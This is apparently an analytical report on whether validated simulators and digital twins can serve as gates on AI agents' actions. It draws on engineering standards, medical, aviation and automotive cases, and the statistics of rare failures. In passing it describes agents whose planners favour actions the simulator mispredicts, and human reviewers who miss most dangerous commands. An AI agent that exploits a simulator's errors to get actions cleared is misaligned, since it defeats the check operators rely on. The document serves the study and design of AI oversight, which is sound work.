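| Deciding alone whether an agent may slow the fans in a hospital's data centre | High | High: doctors lose access to patient records | Enough for a statistical estimate |

A strict simulator gate has the highest possible influence, because it alone determines whether an action goes through. Requiring agents to act *only* through a validated simulator therefore calls for the most validation. Operators can reduce the validation needed by also trying each new kind of action in one hall first, which gives the simulator less influence over the decision. A thermostat that turns up the fans independently of the simulator would also help, by reducing the harm if the simulator wrongly clears an action. The ASME scheme thus gives some support to treating simulation as one kind of evidence among several.

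The scheme works better for a single decision, such as whether a design is good enough, than for repeated decisions. Small risks add up over a gate's roughly 105,000 decisions a year, so engineers would have to assess the risk per year of operation instead of per action.

The FDA advises manufacturers to explain beforehand why their planned tests will be sufficient, to discuss the plan with the agency, and to judge the evidence again once they have the results. Writing the plan first makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad result. But the FDA does not set a level of evidence for any type of device, so people still have to agree on what is sufficient.

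The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes models that rely on machine learning alone. In a hybrid model, it covers only the mechanistic parts. It would therefore apply to the building-energy simulator inside the DCVerse twin but not to the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to that simulator's output.

The FDA has since proposed the same two measures of risk for AI models that inform regulatory decisions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* recounts the agency's hypothetical example, in which a drug on trial has a life-threatening side effect and an AI model alone decides which patients go home and which stay in hospital for monitoring. The FDA would probably rate the model's influence as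 high, and it rates the consequence of a mistake as high too. A simulator that must approve every action an agent takes with dangerous equipment would deserve the same ratings.

### What NASA requires

NASA depends on simulation more than most industries do. Makers of commercial aircraft can reduce risk with hours of test flights, but many space missions are one of a kind, as NASA (2026) explains in the handbook to its simulation standard. The standard, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full version in 2008. The current version, 7009B, dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements.

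Most validation standards require a team to document the simulator's intended use, its assumptions, its known defects, the conditions in which it passed its tests, and the uses those tests justify. Before each new use, someone checks the proposal against the list of permitted uses.

A team may use a simulator outside its domain of validity, but it must attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Anyone who presents results to decision makers must also describe the uncertainty in those results, or say that no estimate exists, and report the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulator.

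NASA's simulation standard sets no minimum score for a simulator. Each team rates its simulator on factors such as validation and the quality of the underlying data, then reports any shortfall from thresholds the project set for itself. A poor simulator can comply if the team reports its faults. This approach works if a competent person reads the report and has the authority to reject the simulator. The standard binds only projects whose own rules adopt it, though NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

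The 2026 handbook extends the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. These models go through the same evaluation as other models, with validation data that are independent of the training data. NASA also looks for evidence that the training data include abnormal conditions and enough noise for the model to handle noisy readings, and it checks whether the model has learned coincidental patterns.

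A self-built world model could in principle pass such an evaluation, provided its developer gives the evaluators access to the training data. NASA notes that even "open" AI models often come without their training data, which can make them difficult or impossible to evaluate. A fast model trained to imitate a slower simulator inherits that simulator's limitations and adds its own. NASA recommends assessing linked models individually and then as a whole.

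### Twins that change between tests

Traditional validation works best when the simulator and the real system stay much the same between tests, but a digital twin changes all the time. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) found a gap between the problems that traditional validation has addressed and those that twins create. Data sources are added and removed, operators use the twin to answer new kinds of question, and the building may age into a condition that nobody considered during the first tests.

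Updating can even hide a fault. If a temperature sensor drifts until it reads one degree too low, a twin that recalibrates itself every night will gradually come to match the faulty readings. Its forecasts will still agree with the sensor, but the air will be a degree warmer than both indicate, and only an independent thermometer would reveal the problem.

The study called for research on how to validate twins continually and how to validate predictions outside the tested conditions. It also said that nobody had established how much of the validation could be automated while a twin is in use. Methods for judging fidelity are mature for some models that use equations to describe one component or one branch of physics. They are less mature for models fitted to data and for systems that join several models, such as a cooling twin that combines airflow, chillers, electrical power and a learned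 component.

The National Academies also expect a digital twin to make predictions beyond the available data, because operators need them to make decisions. But past tests support those predictions least. The committee found no common standards for reporting how people had validated AI and other data-driven models. Experts repeatedly told the committee that the publicity about digital twins exceeded the evidence of success.

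Research on training AI with digital twins has the same weakness. Liu and David reviewed 22 studies and concluded that researchers paid little attention to whether results would carry over from simulation to reality. In nine of the studies, nobody updated the simulator. Eleven updated it automatically with data the twin collected passively. Only two had a way to collect new data on demand, for instance when an agent queried a state outside the simulator's valid range.

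One team dealt with slow simulation partly by lowering the resolution, a change that calls for validating the simulator again. Liu and David also found that the studies described their simulators in little detail, and none included data that would let others check the results. Since 17 of the 22 were about communication networks or robotics, the figures may not hold for other fields.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) take a more careful approach in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. They are building an assurance case for a digital twin of UK airspace, in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim to its evidence and states the assumptions in between. Here the main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. The twin forecasts a range of possible flight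 paths, so one test is how often the real path falls within that range.

Keane and colleagues found that the usual methods of verification and validation could cover many parts of the twin but not some of the newer ones, including its learned predictions of flight paths, the practice scenarios that a language model writes, a planned feed of live data and the connection to AI agents. They do not yet claim that the twin meets its goal, and they describe the assurance case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. They have left safety for later because the agents only train in the twin and do not yet direct real aircraft.

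### An agent asks different questions

An engineer might run the cooling simulator 50 times for a study and look at every result. A gate that checks 288 actions a day, each under 1,000 combinations of weather and server load, runs it 288,000 times a day. If the simulator fails to reach a reliable solution once in 100,000 runs, the engineer will probably never see a failure, but the gate will have about three a day. NASA has people record and explain each error message. Nobody can do that within a five-minute control cycle, so the gate has to block any action whose simulation ends in an unexplained error.

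Agents also reach combinations of conditions that no engineer thought to test. Suppose the simulator has six inputs, and the engineers divide each into low, medium and high. That makes 729 combinations, so 200 trials leave at least 529 untested, even if the trials cover the full range of every input. Human operators rarely stray far from familiar settings, but an agent will choose an untested combination if the simulator predicts a good result.

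An agent can also leave the tested range by succeeding at its task. If operators used to keep the inlet air near 24 °C, most of the old data come from around that temperature. An agent that saves energy will run the hall closer to 27 °C, where the engineers have fewer measurements and less room for error.

An engineer who sees NASA's label for results outside the domain of validity can spend a day thinking about it. A gate has to act quickly, so it needs a rule for responding to the label, such as refusing the action or handing over to the fallback controller. The gate also has to check for itself whether it is still inside the domain. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. On the road, the car must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out what to do if they don't.

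### What carries over to agents

Engineers can keep much of their current practice when an agent will use the simulator. They can verify the code in the same way, and they should still state the intended use, set the pass mark in advance, and keep calibration data apart from test data. NASA's records of assumptions and defects are just as useful, and so is the ASME rule that more influence and more potential harm call for more evidence. But the statement of use has to name the agent, because a test with human users provides little evidence about the conditions an agent will seek out.

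An engineer can work from a paragraph in a manual that describes the simulator's domain of validity, but a gate needs a version that software can check before every action, including which combinations of inputs the engineers have tested. Validation trials also have to include actions that the agent itself proposes, because its planner may favour actions whose results the simulator predicts wrongly. Engineers still lack an agreed method for validating the learned parts of a simulator and twins that update themselves. Until they have one, a gate could use a frozen copy of the twin's model that still receives current sensor readings, and engineers could test each new version before it replaces the old one.

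An experiment with planted faults would show whether automatic checks can do better. In a small server room, one team would block a filter, shift a temperature sensor's reading by a degree or prop open a door without telling the team that runs the twin. The researchers would count how many faults the checks detected before the gate released an action that broke the temperature limit, and how often the checks stopped the gate when nothing was wrong. If the checks detected nearly every fault with few false alarms, a self-updating twin could reasonably keep its approval between human reviews. If they missed slow changes such as a drifting sensor, operators would have to keep using the frozen copy and pay for retests.

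## Where validated simulators already decide what may be deployed

In a few industries, an approved simulator already counts towards the decision to deploy something that could kill people. Medicine has relied on one since 2008, aviation used others to develop its newest collision-avoidance system, and carmakers will soon have worldwide rules for using simulators this way. Nearly all of this simulation happens before deployment. None of these industries uses a simulator to clear every action in service, so their record is better evidence of how far people can trust a validated simulator than of whether clearing every action through one works.

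### Virtual patients in place of animals

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas is an insulin pump with a program that keeps adjusting the dose based on readings from a glucose sensor. An overdose can be fatal, so developers need to test these programs before trying them on people, and they used to do this in animal trials.

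In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal trials of control programs, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulator models how the body absorbs a meal, how glucose and insulin levels then change, and how large the sensor and pump errors may be. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), whose characteristics the developers sampled from the range found in real patients.

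Programs that do well in the simulator still have to be tested in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, warns that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in patients. A simulated day takes less than two seconds, so developers can quickly try extreme situations and discard bad programs. At least one program that passed this stage has also worked in patients. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial with 168 patients of a system that grew out of the University of Virginia's work. Patients using it went from spending 61 percent of their time in the target glucose range to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, though one patient using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Such trials can't show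 how many good programs the simulator wrongly ruled out, because those never reach patients.

The simulator also had a large gap for years after its acceptance. People's response to insulin varies through the day, and many people's blood sugar rises around dawn. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions left out these changes, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, but the 2017 version included them. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the 2017 update as extending the domain of validity from single meals to several meals.

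*Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a version that still had the gap, with 33 virtual patients, and stated that this might make its results for several meals less meaningful. A simulator with a fault like this can still be useful for screening if human trials follow, but it would be much less suitable as the only check on each dose.

### Collision advice computed in advance

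Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The version in use since the 1990s, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer filled in beforehand.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software chooses its advice to pilots. Five quantities describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the last advice given, and the time until the two are too close horizontally. A human-written model gives the probability of each possible next situation, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that the pilot takes a variable time to respond. A collision has a very large penalty, and an alert or a change of advice has a small one. Working backwards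 from the moment of collision, the computer calculates the expected penalty for every possible piece of advice in every situation. In flight, the software estimates where the aircraft probably are and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

A table optimised against a model can exploit the model's errors, just as a planner can. The developers therefore tested it on different models of how aircraft behave near one another, based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. But they alternated between testing and adjusting the system for 15 months, so they gradually optimised it against the test models too.

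In two main rounds of flight tests, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance problems and provided data for correcting the simulators. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes. The team could test near-collisions only in simulation, because the scripted flights had to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times.

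RTCA, the American standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). In simulated encounters, ACAS X had led to fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. Aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then approve the equipment, its installation and the pilots' procedures.

Accident statistics can't yet confirm the improvement. Passenger jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, so even at this rate they would average only one collision every eight or nine years. Regulators can learn more from the report an aircraft automatically broadcasts each time its system advises a manoeuvre.

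ACAS X is also only the last of several safeguards, after route design and air traffic controllers' instructions. Even together, these safeguards can fail. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, although TCAS worked as intended. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

### Cars cannot pass on simulation alone

The European Union has had rules on virtual testing of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle type, a national authority must approve it. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, allows evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also carry out or witness a set of physical tests, such as checking that the vehicle stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle.

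Manufacturers that use simulation must submit a "simulation handbook". It records the simulator's assumptions, the data used to calibrate it, the tests it passed and the uncertainty in its results, much as NASA's standard requires. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. The authority can also run its own physical tests to check the simulator.

But the regulation sets no minimum accuracy, and manufacturers propose and justify their own tolerance. They must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs just as well in scenarios outside the validated set, which no finite number of tests can guarantee.

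The European Union also limited the number of vehicles at risk by capping registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the cap first for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. Francois Guichard, an official involved, expected them to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The forum put the same requirements into two agreements. Countries in one, including the EU's members and Japan, will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other, which has no mutual recognition.

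UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. They are also expected to combine simulation with track and road tests, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules have few fixed pass marks. They depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale, according to a summary of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

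Many details of the rules are still undecided. In October 2026, officials and industry experts held their first workshop on applying them. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that a second phase of negotiation will return to simulator credibility and testing. Japan wants that phase to consider cars in which a single AI model does all the driving, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions. A separate workshop in May discussed virtual testing in vehicle rules more generally, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists safety margins and levels of credibility among the points the participants had yet to settle. The UN rules show what regulators are willing to accept from simulation, but they have no safety record yet.

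### Training air traffic controllers in a twin

The digital twin of UK airspace that Keane and colleagues are assessing belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It covers the upper airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, above about 19,500 feet. It simplifies the busy approaches to London's airports and leaves out military and police flights unless they affect civil traffic.

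Keane and colleagues divide their argument for the twin's accuracy into four parts, which they call strategies, and each part depends on the ones before it:

1. The data entering the twin match the real world.
2. The twin represents those data correctly and can replay recorded flights.
3. Its predictions of flight paths match the replayed flights.
4. The AI agents that use the twin are themselves accurate and realistic.

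This structure helps the team find where an error starts. For example, if a replayed flight already differs from the radar record, the fault can't be in the prediction software. The second part also has known gaps. The twin can't yet simulate aircraft circling in a holding pattern, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, report how accurate the predictions are. They compared the twin with a week of real flights and with BADA, the standard model of aircraft performance. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average errors were:

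| | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin is clearly better than the standard model, but an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still use up the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation that controllers normally keep between aircraft less than five nautical miles apart horizontally. In operation, new radar readings every six seconds would limit how far such an error could grow.

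The team also reproduced 31 exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers. Instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error in every exercise was well below both limits. However, an average can be low despite a few large errors. Also, if two aircraft were each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by five miles, the full separation minimum.

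Qualified assessors then judged AI agents on these exercises much as they would judge trainees. Pepper and colleagues think automatic scores alone would miss the judgement that the job requires. One agent, which follows written rules, was unsatisfactory in all four skills assessed in January 2025 but satisfactory in three in August. Nobody has yet compared this progress inside the twin with live traffic, and the twin has so far replaced no safeguard in live operations. The project plans a live shadow trial, but controlling aircraft is outside its immediate scope, and regulators have no detailed standard for approving such a twin.

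### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described what happened in its 2003 report.

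Crater was a formula for predicting how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Engineers had fitted it to impact tests and mostly used it to assess small pieces of ice. The largest test pieces had a volume of about 50 cubic centimetres, and the foam that hit *Columbia* was about 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large object.

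The formula still gave an answer, predicting a cut deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. For the hard panels along the front edge of the wing, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that ice would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. One possible path for the foam gave an angle of 21 degrees, but the engineers reasoned that foam would not get through because it was lighter than ice.

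After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at one of these panels and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

Both formulas had indicated danger to *Columbia*. The false reassurance often attributed to a model came from people who adjusted the results by judgement. Outside a model's domain of validity, its warnings are as hard to interpret as its approvals, so they are easier to dismiss. A strict gate would have treated both results as failures. That alone would not have solved the problem, because the crew had to come home and had no tested way to repair the wing. But it might have strengthened the case for photographing the wing from orbit, which engineers had requested and managers did not pursue. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early.

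### What the successes had in common

| Simulator | How narrow was the task? | How well did people understand the dynamics? | Real data | Second safeguard | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova | Very: choosing insulin doses | Fairly well, but without daily rhythms until 2017 | Measurements from patients | Human trials | One descendant did well in a large trial |
| ACAS X | Very: advising one manoeuvre | Well for aircraft, less well for pilots | Nine months of radar, then flight tests | Controllers and pilots | Accepted, with too few collisions to measure the benefit |
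| Vehicle simulators | Broad, within stated driving conditions | Well for the car, poorly for other road users | Varies by manufacturer | Track and road tests, reports after sale | Too early to judge |
| UK airspace twin | Moderately: directing flights in one region | Well for aircraft, less well for pilots and airlines | Over 20 million flights | Human assessors, with no live control | Progress in the twin only |
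| Crater | Very: damage from small debris | Only as a formula fitted to tests | Small pieces striking single tiles | No tested repair or rescue | Misjudged damage before a fatal accident |

The diabetes simulator and ACAS X had all four advantages, but two successes can't show which advantage mattered most. A narrow task is not enough, because Crater's task was simpler than either of theirs. The formula had a good record for small debris, but problems arose when it was used for debris hundreds of times larger. Plentiful data isn't enough either, because the UK twin has records of more than 20 million flights and its developers still don't claim to have shown that it is accurate enough.

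The second safeguard has the strongest support. Flight tests found faults in ACAS X after extensive simulation, and human trials protected patients while the diabetes simulator still had a serious gap. The people who approved these systems let each simulator replace a particular test and kept other tests that could reveal its mistakes, so they did not have to believe it was right about everything.

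These few cases probably make simulators look better than they are. Simulators that regulators rejected leave less of a public record, and so do accidents that nobody traced to a faulty simulator.

### An agent with general tools

An agent that can send email, run code and spend money is a poor match for the successful cases. ACAS X chooses from a short list of manoeuvres in a situation that five quantities can describe. Nobody can list everything an email might ask for, and its effect depends on who reads it. The studies of simulated customers found that language models still don't simulate people reliably. Even for air traffic, which is well documented, Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether regulators should assess the twin and the AI agents separately or together, because their interaction could produce behaviour that neither shows alone.

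The agent may also change faster than it can be approved. ACAS X took 15 months to tune and then went through months of flight trials. A company might replace the language model behind its agent several times in that period and would have to repeat the tests each time.

The diabetes simulator's developers added new kinds of insulin and several meals a day step by step, each time with data for the new use. A company could likewise take a more modest approach, starting with tools whose effects it can measure, such as those that change a copied database, and keeping other safeguards for email and payments. It would still have to test the tools together, because a correct database change and a polite email can cause harm if the email goes to every customer in the altered database. The European vehicle rules let manufacturers validate the integrated simulator as well as its parts.

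### A deployment that would be a fair test

Project Bluebird's live shadow trial will be useful, but an agent in shadow mode doesn't affect the aircraft, so the trial can't show what its instructions would have led to. A fair test of a simulator gate needs an agent whose actions take effect, in a job that is more varied than setting fan speeds and where staff can contain failures.

Running a data centre would be a suitable task for a trial. An agent could adjust the cooling, move computing jobs, order spare parts and write instructions to technicians. An outside team would validate a simulator for each kind of action and publish each simulator's domain of validity and pass marks. The agent would then work for a year at 20 separate sites. At ten of them, chosen at random, every action would have to pass in the simulator before the agent could take it. At the others, the same agent would work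 under hard limits and a staged release. Every site would keep independent thermostats and staff who could take over.

The team would compare energy savings, completed work and how often a thermostat or a person had to step in. It would also count false clearances for each kind of action, and carry out a random sample of refused actions under supervision to see how many were harmless.

The case for gating agents with general tools would be much stronger if the gated sites needed fewer rescues without losing most of the savings, and if false clearances stayed rare even for messages to people. If the simulator predicted temperatures well but was poor at predicting what technicians would do, operators would have reason to require it for physical equipment and rely on other safeguards for everything else.

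## Whether people can oversee a simulator's fidelity

In that trial, an outside team would validate the simulators, and somebody would have to notice if they stopped being accurate. Every simulator gate depends on people who can do both for as long as it is in use. Alternatively, they could check something else, such as the agent itself.

### What people could check instead

One option is to study the cooling agent's neural network to find out what the agent is trying to do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Enforcing this rule would require reliably extracting the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. If an engineer concludes that the cooling agent means to keep the servers cool, no temperature reading can confirm this, and the engineer has to repeat the work when the company replaces the network.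 But this check could reveal a harmful intention before the agent has proposed anything.

People could also review each plan, but they would have to predict its effects using a world model in their own heads that nobody has validated. Routine review also works badly, as Anthropic found when its testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A refusal is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't show why the reviewer objected. An engineer who rejects slower fans may expect the air to pass 27 °C, or may expect 26.9 °C and think that is too close to that.

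A simulator is easier to check because its predictions are about matters of fact. If it predicts a peak of 26.4 °C at three o'clock, a sensor will show by four whether it was right. Two engineers who disagree about how much risk to take can still agree on the reading. One validation also serves many decisions. As long as the agent and the building stay much the same, 200 trials can support a gate that handles 105,000 actions a year. These advantages help explain why Stanford's brief called for oversight to cover learned environments too.

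Disputes about values can then be confined to the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A hospital and a games company that share a building could use the same simulator of it but set different temperature limits.

The separation is incomplete, because someone has to choose what the simulator predicts. If it leaves out fan noise, the neighbours can't add a noise limit to the specification. Someone also has to decide which errors matter most, since missing a real hazard can cause a disaster, while predicting failures that never happen may be tolerable. Zou warns that a system's simulator, its run-time monitor and the argument for its safety may each contain a different interpretation of acceptable risk.

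### The arithmetic of rare failures

Common errors are easy to find. If one forecast in ten is badly wrong, 50 trials will almost certainly include a bad one. Rare errors take much longer. Suppose an action that passes in the simulator fails in reality with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

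(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Engineers would need about 315,000 trials without a failure, or three years of normal operation, to show that the cooling gate wrongly clears fewer than one action a year on average. They would need 30 years to show that it fails less than once a decade. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need almost 60 percent more trials.

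*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do so.

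Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far, and there would be about 96 deaths in that time. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because they would have fewer deaths per mile. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough for them.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's test. Its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over that distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but it doesn't complete the test, because the figures don't separate deaths from serious injuries. The result also applies only to the kinds of road the cars used.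 Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Above all, the cars covered these miles in service, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

### A circle in the evidence

Engineers could simulate 275 million miles of driving before any car reached the road, but the results are useful evidence only if simulated crashes happen about as often as real ones. Checking that requires a record of real crashes, which the engineers were using the simulator to avoid collecting.

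*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) proposes a test for such simulators. Engineers estimate the car's failure rate on the road and in the simulator, and they approve the simulator if the two rates very probably differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The estimates can differ because of sampling error in the road data, sampling error in the simulated data, and bias in the simulator. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error in the simulated data.

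In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). To pass, the simulator needs 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The confidence is 83 percent, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence only to 91 percent. The simulator passes after engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 percent).

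They then run 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and estimate a near-miss rate of between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. That range applies only to the simulator. Since the tolerance was two percentage points, the rate on the road could still be anywhere from below 1 percent to almost 5 percent.

Near misses are common enough for this comparison to be useful, but deaths are not. At the human death rate, a car would have about a 99 percent chance of driving a million miles without anyone dying. A simulator in which fatal crashes were impossible would match that record exactly and pass. Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator can pass a comparison with a small real sample because both are wrong in the same way. A failed comparison is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a pass needs support from other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models and of the engineers' work. Zhao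 and colleagues leave the method for combining the comparison with this other evidence to future research.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that makes rare, dangerous traffic situations much more frequent, which helps developers find failures sooner. But estimating a crash rate from those failures requires knowing how often the same situations arise on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) therefore distinguishes evidence that tests can find failures from evidence of how often a system will fail in use. It also warns against counting results as independent when the tests share modelling errors. SimVerity's two simulators shared such an error, since both left out the time a light takes to change.

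### More conditions than anyone can test

Manufacturers often quote how many simulated miles their cars have driven. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this number means little unless manufacturers also show which situations the miles covered. A car can meet any mix of vehicles, speeds and weather at any kind of junction, and there are too many combinations for random testing to provide enough evidence, even over a very large distance.

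Engineers can instead divide the conditions into types and run the same number of trials on each. Zhao and colleagues show that neither this method nor random sampling is always better. Suppose data-centre engineers can run 1,000 trials and have identified 20 types of condition. If the simulator is wrong only when a chiller has failed, a condition present 0.1 percent of the time, random sampling would include about one such trial and equal division would include 50. If it is wrong only on warm afternoons, which make up 30 percent of operation, random sampling would include about 300 such trials and equal division would still include 50.

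The number of errors a team finds is also a poor guide to how much safer the simulator has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could correct dozens of such rare errors in a simulator and barely reduce the risk of a false clearance.

What varies between trials also matters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot has tried, not on how many attempts it has made. By the same reasoning, 3,000 trials in one building provide little evidence about whether a simulator design works in other buildings. Even if it worked in all 20 buildings in a random sample, it could still fail in up to about 14 percent of the rest, at 95 percent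 confidence.

### When the building or the people change

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate can change as filters clog and owners install new racks. Suppose a data centre changes so much that each month's record is little help in predicting the next. If the gate makes *n* decisions in a month without a failure, the upper bound is 3/*n* per decision, or three failures a month, however large *n* is. Only a longer record could lower the bound, but its earlier months would be poor evidence about the data centre as it is now.

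Comparing the simulator's forecasts with sensor readings every day soon reveals a change in the building that puts ordinary forecasts off by half a degree, but it doesn't show how the altered building would behave if a chiller failed.

An agent's actions can also change how people behave, as when human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. Suppose the cooling agent makes it cheaper to run the hall at night. The owner cuts night-time prices, and customers move their heaviest jobs to two in the morning. The engineers set the simulator's range for night-time load using records from years when nights were quiet, so the agent's success has made the simulator's forecasts wrong. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one economic policy may not predict their behaviour under another.

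Running the agent in shadow mode would not reveal this problem, because customers would see no new prices. The operator would have to offer the new prices to some customers, wait for them to adapt, and compare their behaviour with the forecast. That could take months, whereas a temperature forecast takes an hour to check.

### Checking a simulator that belongs to the vendor

An outside evaluator may understand all this and still lack the necessary data. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, assessors can say what evidence they require, but the industry supplies the comparisons with reality and the records behind them. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to measure how thoroughly developers have tested a car in a learned simulator, and this method depends on such records. If the simulator's provider can't report which prompt, random seed, route and driving program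 produced a simulated drive, the developers' claim to have tested enough becomes weak.

A mathematical proof doesn't remove this dependence. Ammann notes that someone who receives a vendor's proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system they are buying. She suggests adapting methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement to another without revealing the private information behind it.

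An evaluator can partly check a simulator's fidelity without seeing its code. It could choose 300 conditions, have the vendor submit a forecast for each, and then measure the results with its own thermometers. The vendor could not choose easy conditions or adjust its forecasts afterwards. If no forecast missed by more than the agreed margin, the upper bound on the rate of such misses would be 1 percent. But ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 conditions, so the evaluator would have to look inside the simulator for other evidence.

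### Checking only what the decision depends on

People don't have to check every prediction a simulator can make. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the necessary level of detail depends on the safety specification and on how people will use the system. For the cooling gate, an error of one degree matters when the predicted peak is 26.4 °C but not when it is 22 °C. Engineers can therefore run most of their trials on actions whose predicted peak is close to the limit, and fewer on other actions, to check that very large errors are rare.

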